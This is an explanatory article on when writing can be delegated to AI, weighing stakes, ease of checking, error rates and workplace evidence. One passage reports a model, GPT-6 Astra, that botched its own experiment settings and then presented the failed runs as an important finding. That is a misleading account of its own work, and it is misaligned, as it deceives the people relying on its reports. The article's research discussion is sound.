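# When it is acceptable to let AI write for you: low-stakes and high-stakes text

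## What the distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes writing claims

A large language model is an AI system, trained on text, that writes new text in response to an instruction. People now use these models to draft much of what they send or sign under their own names, and employers and governments have had to decide which texts a person may delegate. A common answer is to judge by how much harm an error could do. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence*, written for federal public servants, gives an email inviting colleagues to a team-building event as its first example of a low-risk use. Its higher-risk examples include a summary of information about a client, meaning a member of the public who deals with a government service.

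An invitation to colleagues and a client summary may be the same length, but they have different consequences. If the invitation is unclear, the colleagues write back to ask which room to go to. An officer may read the client summary before deciding whether somebody qualifies for a benefit, and the Government of Canada warns that such a summary can affect how the officer views and decides the case.

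The guide's other low-risk example, editing a draft document that will go through further reviews and approvals, is a little odd on this account. The document could be about anything, including pension rules. The risk is low because a person wrote the draft and other people will read it before it takes effect. So even this short official list doesn't separate the harm a text can do from how people handle it.

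### A threshold or a sliding scale

The stakes rule is the view that writers may delegate to AI when the stakes are low, but that high stakes either rule out delegation or place stricter conditions on it. The rule therefore has two versions. The strict version sets a threshold above which nobody may delegate, however carefully they would check the result. The graded version allows delegation at any level of stakes but requires more care from the writer as the stakes rise.

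Canadian public servants have to follow both forms. Their government tells them to tailor safeguards to each use, which is the graded form. It also tells them not to use generative AI "when factual accuracy or data integrity is needed", or to recommend, make or interpret policy. The Government of Canada's *Generative AI in your daily work*, a shorter companion page, rules out using it for legal advice, policy advice and fact-checking. The page warns against delegating tasks that a person should complete, but gives no test for identifying them.

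Taken literally, the ban on uses that need factual accuracy would cover almost everything a government writes, including the team invitation, which has to give the right date. Yet the same guide lets public servants draft briefing notes with AI if they make sure the content is accurate and tell their managers. The ban is probably best read as applying where nobody can verify the output, but the two instructions are still hard to reconcile.

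Under the graded form, high-stakes text can require very thorough checking. The expected loss from a draft is *p* × *m* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that it contains a harmful error, *m* is the share of such errors that the writer's checking misses, and *L* is the loss if one gets through. Suppose a writer accepts a check that misses half of all errors when an error costs $100. If an error costs $10,000 and *p* stays the same, the check may miss only one error in 200 to keep the expected loss the same. Probably few people check that well. Those who do may spend longer checking than they would have spent writing the text. Delegation is then pointless, so the graded rule has the same effect as the strict one.

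Defenders of a threshold can add that people often skip the check. One danger the Canadian guide describes is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Much of the disagreement between the two forms is therefore about whether people check a text more carefully when more depends on it. How easy the text is to check also matters, and some proposals weigh that directly against the consequences of an error.

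### What can be lost, and by whom

"Stakes" here means what can be lost, and by whom, if a text is wrong or badly judged. They depend on both how severe the loss is, since losing an income is worse than wasting half an hour, and how many people it affects. The Canadian guide urges caution with web posts and social media partly because of their reach, though each reader might lose very little. Wrong opening hours on a government website send thousands of people on a short, wasted trip, while a wrong client summary can cause one person a serious loss. A rule based on "high stakes" needs some way to compare the two. Some lawmakers avoid the comparison by listing high-risk uses in advance.

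The stakes also depend on how easily a mistake can be reversed. A second email can correct a mistake in an invitation. Someone refused a benefit may be able to appeal, but their rent still falls due in the meantime, and an appeal only helps if they find out that something went wrong.

It also matters who bears the loss. A writer can choose to risk her own embarrassment, but the client in the Canadian example has not agreed to any risk and may never learn that AI wrote the summary. A single error can also harm several people in different ways. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, mention that a false statement generated in a medical setting could threaten a patient's life, and that physicians worry about malpractice cases.

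That example introduces the last dimension, the kind of loss, which may be money, health, liberty or trust. Trust is the difficult case because a sender can lose it without making a factual error. Inaccurate public statements do erode trust, as the Canadian guide says, but a bereaved reader may also mind very much who wrote a condolence letter, even though such a letter is hard to get factually wrong.

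### How much of the work the machine does

Delegation comes in degrees, and four of them are worth separating:

1. A person writes the text and has AI correct it.
2. A person supplies notes and has AI turn them into prose.
3. A person gives a bare instruction, such as "write a letter refusing this request", and AI supplies the content as well as the wording.
4. A person sends the output unread.

Sending the text without reading it can follow any of the other three, so the four don't quite form a single scale. It is most dangerous after a bare instruction, because then nobody has thought about the content.

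Suppose a caseworker must summarise a client's file for the officer who will rule on an unemployment claim, and her department has cleared an AI tool for personal information. She reads the file, writes that the employer laid the client off in March, and has the AI fix her grammar. The most likely harm is an altered word, which she can spot by comparing two short versions. Now suppose she instead pastes in the whole file, asks for a summary and forwards it unread, and the AI has written that the client resigned in March. In many benefit systems, that error could lead the officer to reject the claim. The second use is far more dangerous, but a rule based only on stakes treats the two alike because the client, the officer and the possible loss are the same. The second use may well be more dangerous than most uses of AI on higher-stakes documents that people wrote and reread themselves.

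In practice, people's requests range from spelling corrections to whole drafts. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to classify about 1.1 million ChatGPT messages and found that about two-thirds of writing requests were to modify text the user had supplied. That category is broader than light correction. It includes translation and summaries as well as editing, so the caseworker's pasted file would count. In the writing experiment in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), 38% of requests were for editing, 30% were for whole drafts and only 3% were for spelling or grammar. *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025) describes participants who had the chatbot generate most or all of an essay while they guided it with comments. Many started with a generated draft, and generated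 text often went straight into the final essay.

Writers may drift towards the heavier degrees of AI help. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which AI suggestions for single sentences did not improve the quality of people's writing. Suggestions for whole paragraphs improved quality and productivity, but writers felt less satisfied and less ownership of the text. If that holds generally, AI is most useful to writers when it takes over more of the text.

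### Why fluent text can be false

Chatterji and colleagues describe a language model as a function that takes in a string of words and returns a probability for every possible next word (strictly, every possible next token, a chunk of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word). To write a letter, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the string and runs the function again, several hundred times. Developers set the function's billions of numerical weights in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text. In post-training, they adjust them further so that the model responds well to requests, for example by rewarding responses that a second model grades highly.

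The basic procedure for generating text has no step that compares a sentence with the facts, although many chatbots can now search the web, which helps. In scholarly references, surname, year, title and journal appear in that order so often in training text that a model reproduces the format reliably. But no pattern reveals which author wrote which article. If that fact appeared rarely or never in the training text, the model still assigns some probability to plausible titles, and the program picks one. The result is a fabricated citation, meaning a reference to a source that does not exist or does not support the claim.

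Kalai and Vempala proved that a pure predictor of text must generate some falsehoods, even under ideal conditions, if it is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies. Their theorem gives a minimum rate for falsehoods about facts that nobody could work out systematically.

The theorem doesn't explain why post-training hasn't fixed the problem, since developers could reward a model for saying that it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame the way developers grade their models. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, which is better than zero, so developers who tune a model to do well on such tests are tuning it to guess. If a wrong answer lost a point, a guess with probability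 *q* of being right would score 2*q* − 1 on average, and would beat "I don't know" only when *q* was above one half. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the most influential tests to change their scoring. Missing knowledge is only part of the problem. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) examines cases in which a model reaches its answer by a faulty shortcut even though it can supply the relevant facts when asked for them separately.

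The earlier multiplication held *p* fixed, but the chance of an error often rises with the harm it would do. A team invitation contains perhaps three facts, all of which the sender knows, whereas an expert report is full of names, dates, figures and references. Many of these are the arbitrary facts that models get wrong, and the false ones read as smoothly as the true ones. The greater chance of error and the greater harm together support the stakes rule better than the harm alone.

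### How much people use AI to write

*Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp) gives Gallup survey results for the second quarter of 2026. Of US workers, 52% used AI in their jobs. The most common use was help with writing and editing, reported by 51% of those users, or roughly a quarter of the workforce. A later Gallup article, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), reports that frequent users say they now spend less time writing, though most notice no change in mental effort.

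ChatGPT usage data also support this. In June 2025, people sent about 716 million work-related messages a day from consumer accounts, and around 40% of these, or some 290 million, were for writing. The proportion seems stable. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that writing made up 39.64% of work-related conversations in OpenAI's published usage data and 38.32% in an Australian sample from a different collection. The number of users has grown from 700 million to more than 1 billion, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). These ChatGPT figures exclude accounts that companies run for their staff, so they miss a good deal of office writing.

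Researchers have to estimate AI use in particular kinds of text from statistical traces in the wording. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that in late 2024 the AI-assisted share of text was roughly 18% in US consumers' financial complaints, up to 24% in corporate press releases, nearly 14% in United Nations press releases, and just under 10% in small firms' job advertisements. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) covers projects funded by Japan's main public research grant scheme. A classifier marked 2,321 of the 12,101 abstracts for 2026, or 19.2%, as AI-generated.

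*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. It also cites an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, which found AI use in roughly 9%, mostly in small local papers. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith et al., 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found AI text in 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, and in over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Both studies sampled the same public archive and used the same detector. Much of the gap between 24% and 10% probably comes from method, because Visokay and colleagues correct for the detector's mistakes, including the AI text it misses, while the Pew team counts only the pages the detector flags.

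Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in around one in ten .com pages in 2026 and in about 1% of .gov and .edu pages, which may suggest that people delegate less where more is at stake. The .gov figure rests on about five flagged pages out of 669, but Visokay and colleagues also find much less AI text on government and university sites, even after allowing for differences in language and page length. However, government sites may simply keep more old pages, and the Japanese abstracts, which are formal texts by experts, show about the same share of AI text as consumers' complaints. A detector also can't show how a text was written. A researcher who had AI rework her own careful draft and one who never read what it produced may both be among the 2,321.

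## A proposal to sort tasks by the cost of error and the ease of checking

*Beware of botshit*, by the management scholars Hannigan, McCarthy and Spicer (2024), proposes a scheme that sorts tasks by how serious an error would be and how easily the text can be checked. "Botshit" is their word for false chatbot output that a person uncritically uses for a task. A notice of a tenant's new rent and a forecast of next year's rents can both cost somebody a lot of money if they are wrong. The scheme separates them because a housing officer can check the notice against the tenant's file in a minute, but nobody can check the forecast until next year.

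### Two questions and four modes

Hannigan and colleagues sort tasks by how much it matters that the AI's output is true and how easily the user can verify it. They adapted both criteria from risk management, where people assess how severe a failure would be and how likely somebody is to detect it. Truth matters most where patients, employees' safety or large investments are at risk, and least where a task is cheap and easy to reverse. Output is easy to verify when a settled source exists, such as a dictionary. It is hard to verify when someone would have to assemble the evidence, as in an analysis of competitors, and may be impossible to verify when it is about the future.

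The answers give four modes of working with AI. The writing tasks in this table are illustrations added here.

| Mode | How much accuracy matters | Ease of checking | A writing task that fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Little | Easy | An invitation to a team event | Black boxing |
| Automated | A lot | Easy | A notice of a tenant's new rent | Routinisation |
| Augmented | Little | Hard | A list of possible themes for a staff conference | Ignorance |
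| Authenticated | A lot | Hard | An expert report on why a bridge cracked | Miscalibration |

In the autonomous mode, the organiser of the team event can leave the invitation to AI. The risk is "black boxing", in which people hand over tasks without understanding the tool and so don't know where it fails. Hannigan and colleagues suggest that users learn how their company's chatbot works and what data went into it.

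The rent notice needs more care. AI can draft it, but the housing officer should check the name, amount and date against the file before sending it. Hannigan and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses AI to pre-approve loans while a trained banker still signs off each one. The danger is routinisation, where the officer stops checking after two hundred correct notices. To prevent this, Hannigan and colleagues propose requiring staff to do some of the work by hand from time to time, even when they don't strictly need to.

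Nobody can verify that a conference theme will succeed, but a bad suggestion does almost no harm because the organisers will sift and rewrite the list anyway. "Ignorance" here means overlooking what the AI offers, including good ideas that people dismiss because a machine produced them. One proposed solution is to hide which suggestions came from the chatbot.

The bridge report is the difficult case because it may determine who pays for the repairs, and the engineer can't look up the cause. Under the scheme, she can still delegate to the AI, but she should question and cross-check every claim and commit to its answer only as far as the evidence allows. She may trust the AI too much or too little (miscalibration), so Hannigan and colleagues recommend recording how often its output turns out to be right, as good forecasters do with their own predictions.

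This is a graded stakes rule with ease of checking added. It conflicts with the strict version because it permits AI to draft important texts. Hannigan and colleagues accept that the modes overlap, and a single document can fall into several of them. The bridge report contains references that anyone can look up, a load calculation that a second engineer can repeat, and an opinion about the cause that neither method can settle. Sorting individual statements would probably make more sense than sorting whole documents. The scheme also addresses only whether text is true, so it would put a short condolence letter in the autonomous mode, regardless of how the bereaved reader might feel.

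The largest gap in the proposal is that neither question covers how often the AI is wrong, or how often a person would be. Project managers who rate risks by severity and detectability normally rate their likelihood too.

### Why a costlier error calls for better evidence

The idea that care should increase with the stakes is older than AI. In "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist must decide how much evidence is enough to accept one, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

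Decision theory gives an exact threshold for accepting a claim. Suppose that accepting a false claim does harm *A*, rejecting a true one does harm *R*, and the claim has probability *q* of being true. Accepting it has the lower expected harm when (1 − *q*)*A* is less than *qR*, or when *q* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *R*). The claim needs to be more than 50% likely if the two mistakes are equally bad, and more than 99% likely if accepting a false claim is 99 times as bad as rejecting a true one.

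Heather Douglas extended the argument in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000). Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis, and Douglas pointed out that scientists face it long before they reach a conclusion. In her example of dioxin research, pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on different occasions and disagreed about which showed tumours. Calling a doubtful slide cancerous risks needless regulation, and calling it harmless risks letting people be poisoned. Similarly, an AI summary of a file reflects choices about which facts to include and whether to call an injury "minor". If the caseworker checks only the summary's conclusion, she accepts all of those choices without reviewing them.

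Richard Jeffrey made the main objection to Rudner in 1956. He argued that a scientist need not accept or reject anything, because she can report how probable the hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who have to act. Rudner had tried to answer this in advance by saying that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted a claim about that probability. Gregor Betz (2013) made a related objection to Douglas, arguing that scientists can hedge their findings, for instance by giving a wide range, until what they assert is beyond reasonable doubt.

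Both objections have some force for an expert report, where the writer can state uncertainty. They are much weaker for a rent notice, which must give a figure. Even in the report, the engineer can hedge an AI's statements properly only if she has some independent idea of how reliable they are.

### Whether stakes change what a writer knows

A person who signs a text usually vouches for it, which means she implies that she has grounds for what it says and will answer for it. Some philosophers think the stakes affect whether she knows the text is true.

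Keith DeRose's bank cases (1992) are the standard example. A man drives to the bank on a Friday to deposit his pay, sees long queues and suggests coming back on Saturday. He was there on a Saturday two weeks ago, so he says he knows it will be open. In the second version he has the same evidence, but a large cheque will bounce if the money isn't in the account by Monday, and his wife reminds him that banks change their hours. He now says he doesn't know, and goes in to ask. DeRose thinks both statements are true, because the standard for "knowing" is higher in the second conversation. Jason Stanley, in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), thinks someone with more to lose needs better evidence in order to know, even if she hasn't noticed what is at stake.

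DeRose's critics reply that speakers don't notice this change in meaning. The man seems to be taking back the kind of claim he made earlier, rather than using "know" in a stricter sense. The trouble with Stanley's view is that a caseworker could stop knowing that a client was laid off merely because the client's claim became more valuable, even though her file hasn't changed. Many philosophers would say instead that higher stakes change what people can sensibly do with their knowledge.

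An experiment about writing shows how hard this is to settle. Ángel Pinillos (2012) asked people how many times a student would have to proofread a paper before he knew it had no typos. The typical answer was two when little depended on the paper and five when a lot did. Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer (2015) then replaced "knows" with "believes" and found much the same pattern, so people may just have been reporting how many times the student ought to check.

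A rule for delegation doesn't need to settle the dispute over whether a writer who skips a check has merely been careless or has also vouched for something she doesn't know. All sides agree that she should check more carefully before she signs something that could do more harm, just as they agree that the man with the large cheque should go in and ask.

### The arithmetic of delegating

Rudner's argument is about a single claim, but a writer usually has to choose between two ways of producing a document. She can compare them with this formula:

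Net benefit of delegation = *b* − *c* − [*p*(1 − *d*) − *h*]*L*

Here *b* is the value of the time saved and *c* is the cost of checking. AI makes a harmful error with probability *p*, and checking catches a share *d* of those errors, so *p*(1 − *d*) is the chance that one gets through. A person writing without AI lets one through with probability *h*, after any rereading she normally does. Each error that gets through causes a loss of *L*. The bracket is the extra risk from using AI, and it is negative if the checked AI draft is safer than the person's own.

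The numbers below are invented, to show how the formula behaves.

| | Invitation, unchecked | Expert report, good check | Expert report, poor check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved (*b*) | $5 | $300 | $300 |
| Cost of checking (*c*) | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| AI error rate (*p*) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Share of errors caught (*d*) | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Human error rate (*h*) | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Loss per error (*L*) | $20 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
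| AI errors that get through | 2% | 0.2% | 1% |
| **Net benefit** | **+$4.80** | **+$800** | **−$800** |

For the invitation, AI is twice as likely as the organiser to get something wrong, but using it is still worthwhile because the extra errors cost 20 cents on average and the time saved is worth $5. For the expert report, using AI is as safe as having the expert write alone if the check catches 70% of errors. The AI-assisted report is safer than hers if the check catches 90%, and twice as risky if it catches half.

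A strict threshold could also come from this formula. When AI with checking leaves more errors than a person would, delegation costs more than it saves once the loss per error exceeds (*b* − *c*)/[*p*(1 − *d*) − *h*]. This limit is $500 for the invitation and $40,000 for the report with the poor check. The report with the good check has no such limit.

### How high stakes can favour AI

If an error in the expert report cost $2 million instead of $200,000, the net benefit of using AI would rise from $800 to $6,200 with the good check and fall from −$800 to −$9,800 with the poor one. As the potential loss grows, the time saved hardly matters, and the better process is the one that makes fewer harmful errors. If that process includes AI, an expert who refuses to use it because the report is important makes a harmful error more likely.

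This is a serious problem for the strict stakes rule, which is based on the assumption that the human process is safer. That is a factual assumption, which may often be true but could be false for some kinds of documents.

However, the argument is easy to overuse. The example gives AI the same 2% error rate for both documents, which is generous for the expert report. At 6%, using AI for that report would only break even, even with the good check. Assuming that a check catches 90% of errors is also optimistic, given how many mistakes doctors and police officers miss when they review AI drafts. And the formula adds up gains and losses even when they fall on different people, such as a caseworker who saves an hour and a client who loses a benefit.

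Whether to let AI draft a report also depends on the alternatives. A person can write it herself and then have AI look for mistakes, which may lower *h*. Research on peer review gives some idea of how useful that would be. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. The AI reviewers raised more significant points than the humans, but their points were less often correct. One of the three AI reviewers, GPT-5.2, still scored higher than the top-rated human reviewer on the overall quality of its points. A writer who used such a reviewer would have to reject the wrong criticisms, but she would understand the text she started from.

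### How much AI damages a document it edits

Researchers have measured parts of the formula for real documents, but rarely all of it at once. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduced DELEGATE-52, a test of whether AI can edit a document repeatedly without damaging it. The test covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, recipes and crystallography, and uses real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens.

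The method needs no reference answer because each task comes with its reverse. In one example, the AI splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense and then, in a fresh session, merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect editor would return the original accounts. Software written for each domain compares the result with the original, so that changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms is not penalised and changing it to 800 grams is penalised heavily. The researchers ran ten such round trips in a row, making 20 edits, with no human correction.

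Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The best three were Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a final score of 80.9%, Claude 4.6 Opus with 73.1%, and GPT 5.4 with 71.5%. On average, these three corrupted about 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 models was about 50%. They called a model ready for a domain if it still scored at least 98% after 20 edits. Most models reached that level only for Python code. Gemini reached it in 11 of the 52 domains.

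After the first round trip, the three leading models still scored between 94% and 97%. Most of the later loss came from a few edits in which a document suddenly lost at least ten points, and 55% of GPT 5.4's runs contained at least one of these. Weaker models mostly deleted material, whereas the leading ones tended to keep it but introduce errors. Those errors are worse for someone checking the result, because an altered figure is harder to notice than a missing section. Scores fell further on long documents. GPT 5.4 finished at 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of about 10,000. Giving four of the models tools for editing files and running code made their results worse, although Laban and colleagues note that their set-up was basic.

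The most useful finding for the stakes rule is that the risk depends heavily on how people use AI. One edit that somebody checks carries a very different risk from 20 that nobody reads. But DELEGATE-52 measures something closer to *p* than to the whole bracket in the formula. It has no human comparison, and an accountant who split and merged the same ledger ten times would also make mistakes. The models date from early 2026 or before, and progress has been fast. The version of GPT 4o in the test was 16 months older than GPT 5.4 and scored 14.7%.

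### AI documents against professionals' documents

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test run by OpenAI, is the largest direct comparison of AI with people. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks based on work they had done, and other professionals compared the AI's document with the human one without being told which was which. The published comparison used 220 tasks, and grading each pair took over an hour. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested in 2025. Graders rated 47.6% of its documents as good as or better than the professional's.

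By April 2026 the figures were much higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to an October 2026 EconoTimes article, OpenAI did not publish a GDPval result for its later model GPT-6 Astra.

On GDPval, GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in about five out of six tasks, but on DELEGATE-52 it corrupted more than a quarter of the average document over 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved documents best of the 19 models on DELEGATE-52 but scored lowest of these four on GDPval. The two tests measure different skills. GDPval tests whether a model can produce one piece of work from a full brief, while DELEGATE-52 tests whether it can edit a document without changing anything it wasn't asked to change.

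A document can win in GDPval and still contain errors. Graders weighed structure, style and relevance along with correctness, so a well-presented document with one disastrously wrong number might win. Two graders agreed only 71% of the time. Some graders could probably guess which document came from AI, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The test also excludes tasks that involve personal information or communication between individuals, such as the caseworker's client summary and most correspondence.

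The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that win rates were lowest for plain text, at 14% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 22% for GPT-5. Claude won 46% of the time with PDFs. Part of the gap may come from the tasks, because the plain-text tasks came from different occupations.

Studies of medical documents come closer to the formula, since some count both AI and human errors. *One note in three* (2026) is about AI scribes, which draft a doctor's note from a consultation. It cites a comparison by Palm and colleagues (2025), who worked for a vendor and found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of notes that physicians wrote for the same consultations. If those figures were right and the errors equally harmful, a doctor would need to catch only a little over a third of the AI's errors to make its notes as reliable as her own. However, the comparison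 relied on a single yes-or-no rating, and *One note in three* reasonably questions a standard that finds hallucinations in a fifth of physicians' notes.

The method of counting errors can greatly change the measured error rate. *One note in three* describes another vendor's study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%. Either the automated reviewer raised many false alarms or the clinicians missed most of the errors.

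Some researchers test instead whether experts can tell AI documents from human ones, which is weaker evidence. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), 32 clinicians each compared five pairs of clinical case reports, one generated and one published. Most picked out the generated report in three or fewer of the five pairs, which counted as failing to identify it consistently. But someone guessing at random would fail that test 81% of the time, and a clinician who could spot the AI report in 65% of pairs would still fail it 57% of the time. Specialists did better in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), where 64% of responses correctly distinguished a human expert's summary from those by Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The human summaries also scored slightly higher overall, though all three models were old by then. One specialist recognised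 the expert's summary but thought GPT-4o's might be more useful because it gave dosing ranges.

The newest tests use ordinary work from one organisation, the research group Epoch AI. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how Epoch gave six models 11 of its own tasks, including short research reports. Each model got one attempt, no help and roughly the information a new employee would have. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test of those two newer models and four others, in which again none met the standard for employees.

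AI looks much worse in these results than in GDPval's. Epoch's tasks are less fully specified, and it judges AI by the standard it sets for its staff, which they may not always meet either. Its sample is also very small. But for a high-stakes document, whether the text meets every requirement may be a better test than whether it wins a comparison. Epoch has already partly automated one task on that basis. It dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

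The kind of error also seems to be changing. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who tried the model before its launch, judged that its weaknesses were no longer simple errors or hallucinations and were harder to describe. In an example from Hong and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A reader can look up a fabricated citation in a few minutes, but to catch this mistake they would have to check the experiment's settings and know what they should have been.

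## Routine workplace email

An email that moves a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday is as easy to check and correct as the team invitation, and it is unlikely to contain the kind of mistakes that led Epoch to reject AI reports. Such emails are the usual example of acceptable delegation, and even people who distrust AI writing tend to allow them.

### Why writers hand over their email

For *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people, from academics to a fantasy writer, about when they wanted a text to feel like their own. This depended on how much time they had, how important the task was, how confident they were in their own skill and how much they trusted the AI. They cared least about ownership in routine emails and simple professional messages. One participant said of an unimportant email, "I would give it almost all the work,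 honestly." On an important project, the same person would treat AI like an editor whose suggestions they could accept or reject. Another was happy to let Gmail supply "Yours sincerely", though they found this ironic.

These writers were following their own graded stakes rule. But the first participant was talking about what was important "to me", and someone who sorts email that way will sometimes misjudge how much it matters to the reader. For example, a manager may spend only a minute on a reply that decides whether an assistant can leave early for a hospital appointment.

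Fifteen interviews can show how people reason about delegation, but not how common that reasoning is. The participants agreed that they wanted the final say over the text whatever the stakes, which would rule out sending a draft unread.

### The boilerplate test

The philosopher P. D. Magnus is generally sceptical of AI drafts. In a blog post, *On writing and thinking*, he accepts them for formulaic things like work emails and formal proposals, but only where the writer might just as well start from standard wording found online and change the details.

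Magnus argues that "outsourcing the writing is outsourcing the thinking," because people often start writing with a murky idea and only work out what they think as they put it into words. Where several answers are reasonable, the one a writer comes to believe depends partly on the argument she builds. If a chatbot builds it, she may adopt a view that she never worked out.

The boilerplate test often gives the same answer as the stakes rule, but it measures something different. A landlord's notice ending a tenancy is mostly standard wording, yet the tenant can lose their home. A three-line reply to a colleague who asks whether her plan is any good has low stakes, but no template could supply it. Under Magnus's test, AI may draft the notice but not the reply, while a strict stakes rule gives the opposite result. The case for delegation is strongest where both permit it, as with the email about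 the meeting.

Magnus discusses a possible counterexample from the mathematician Terence Tao, who suggested that mathematicians should be able to give AI a sketch of a proof and get back a finished paper. Magnus replies that Tao also wanted AI to produce a formal version that separate software could check, and that the thesis of a philosophy paper often changes as its author writes it. Office email can resemble either case. One writer in Reza and colleagues' study has ChatGPT turn messy bullet points into a letter. If the bullet points already settle what the letter should say, little thinking is left to outsource.

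A chatbot may fill in details the sender left out, so its draft needs a more careful read than a template does. If a sender asks AI to confirm a delivery and forgets to mention the day, the draft may include a plausible day that nobody agreed to. A template would have a blank for the date, which is hard to miss.

### The argument from saved attention

The case for delegating routine email to AI is that workers have limited attention. A worker who spends an hour wording reminders and acknowledgements can't spend that hour on a client with an unusual problem. On this view, delegating these emails is acceptable because the stakes are low, and it is a good idea because it frees time for work that needs it more.

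Yukita, Miller and Mackenzie (2025) make a similar assumption in *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition*. They treat drafting emails as typical office writing and assume that office workers mainly want to finish the task with less time and effort. In their account, AI changes the work from planning, writing and reviewing to planning, delegating and reviewing. For very short messages, such as "Thursday at three is fine", delegating and reviewing often take more effort than writing.

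There is good evidence that AI can save time on email. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) report a six-month field experiment with 7,137 workers, a randomly chosen half of whom got an AI tool built into their email and office software. Those who used it regularly spent at least two hours less on email each week, though part of the saving may have come from reading, since the tool also summarised messages. The researchers, most of whom worked for Microsoft, which sells the tool, found no clear shift in the mix of tasks people did, so the saved time didn't visibly go to harder work. Gallup's finding that frequent AI users write for fewer hours but don't notice less mental effort is consistent with this.

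The argument also leaves out the reader's attention. Suppose AI saves a manager five minutes on a message to 40 people but makes it wordier, so each of them spends eight more seconds reading it. The office loses time overall, even if the message is accurate.

### Workslop and the reader's time

In a 2025 survey, BetterUp Labs and Stanford University's Social Media Lab asked 1,150 full-time US desk workers about what they called "workslop", AI-generated content that looks like good work but does little to advance the task. AB magazine's *Stop the workslop* reports that it often appears in documents, slides and emails, and tends to be too long, hard to read or missing important context.

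According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40% of the workers had received workslop in the previous month, and they estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received. Each incident took an average of one hour and 56 minutes to deal with. Fifty-three percent of employees admitted to sending workslop at least some of the time. The Decoder's *AI-generated workslop is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that 40% came from coworkers of similar rank, 18% went from staff to their managers and 16% went from managers to staff.

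BetterUp puts the cost of workslop at $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people. The yearly figure is $186 multiplied by 12 months and by 4,000 employees, the number affected if 40% receive workslop. BetterUp sells professional training and coaching, as Coacci (2025) notes in *Fortune*, so it benefits if employers believe that careless AI use is expensive.

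The $9 million also overstates the cost of AI, because people spent time fixing each other's poor work before chatbots existed. Liebscher of BetterUp told AB magazine that the nearly two hours spent on each incident was about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. If cost is proportional to time, those 20 minutes account for about $32 of the $186 and $1.5 million of the $9 million.

Even the smaller figure relies on people's memories of how long a task took and their guesses that AI had written the text. People might not notice when a clear email was written by AI, and the survey's headline figures don't compare the time such emails save with the time workslop wastes. The survey supports the modest conclusion that some senders save effort by shifting it to their colleagues.

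The stakes rule doesn't handle this problem well because it is based on how bad an error would be, and a bloated email may contain no errors. A sender can avoid most of the problem by cutting the draft before sending it, although this uses up some of the time she saved.

### How employees judge a manager who uses AI

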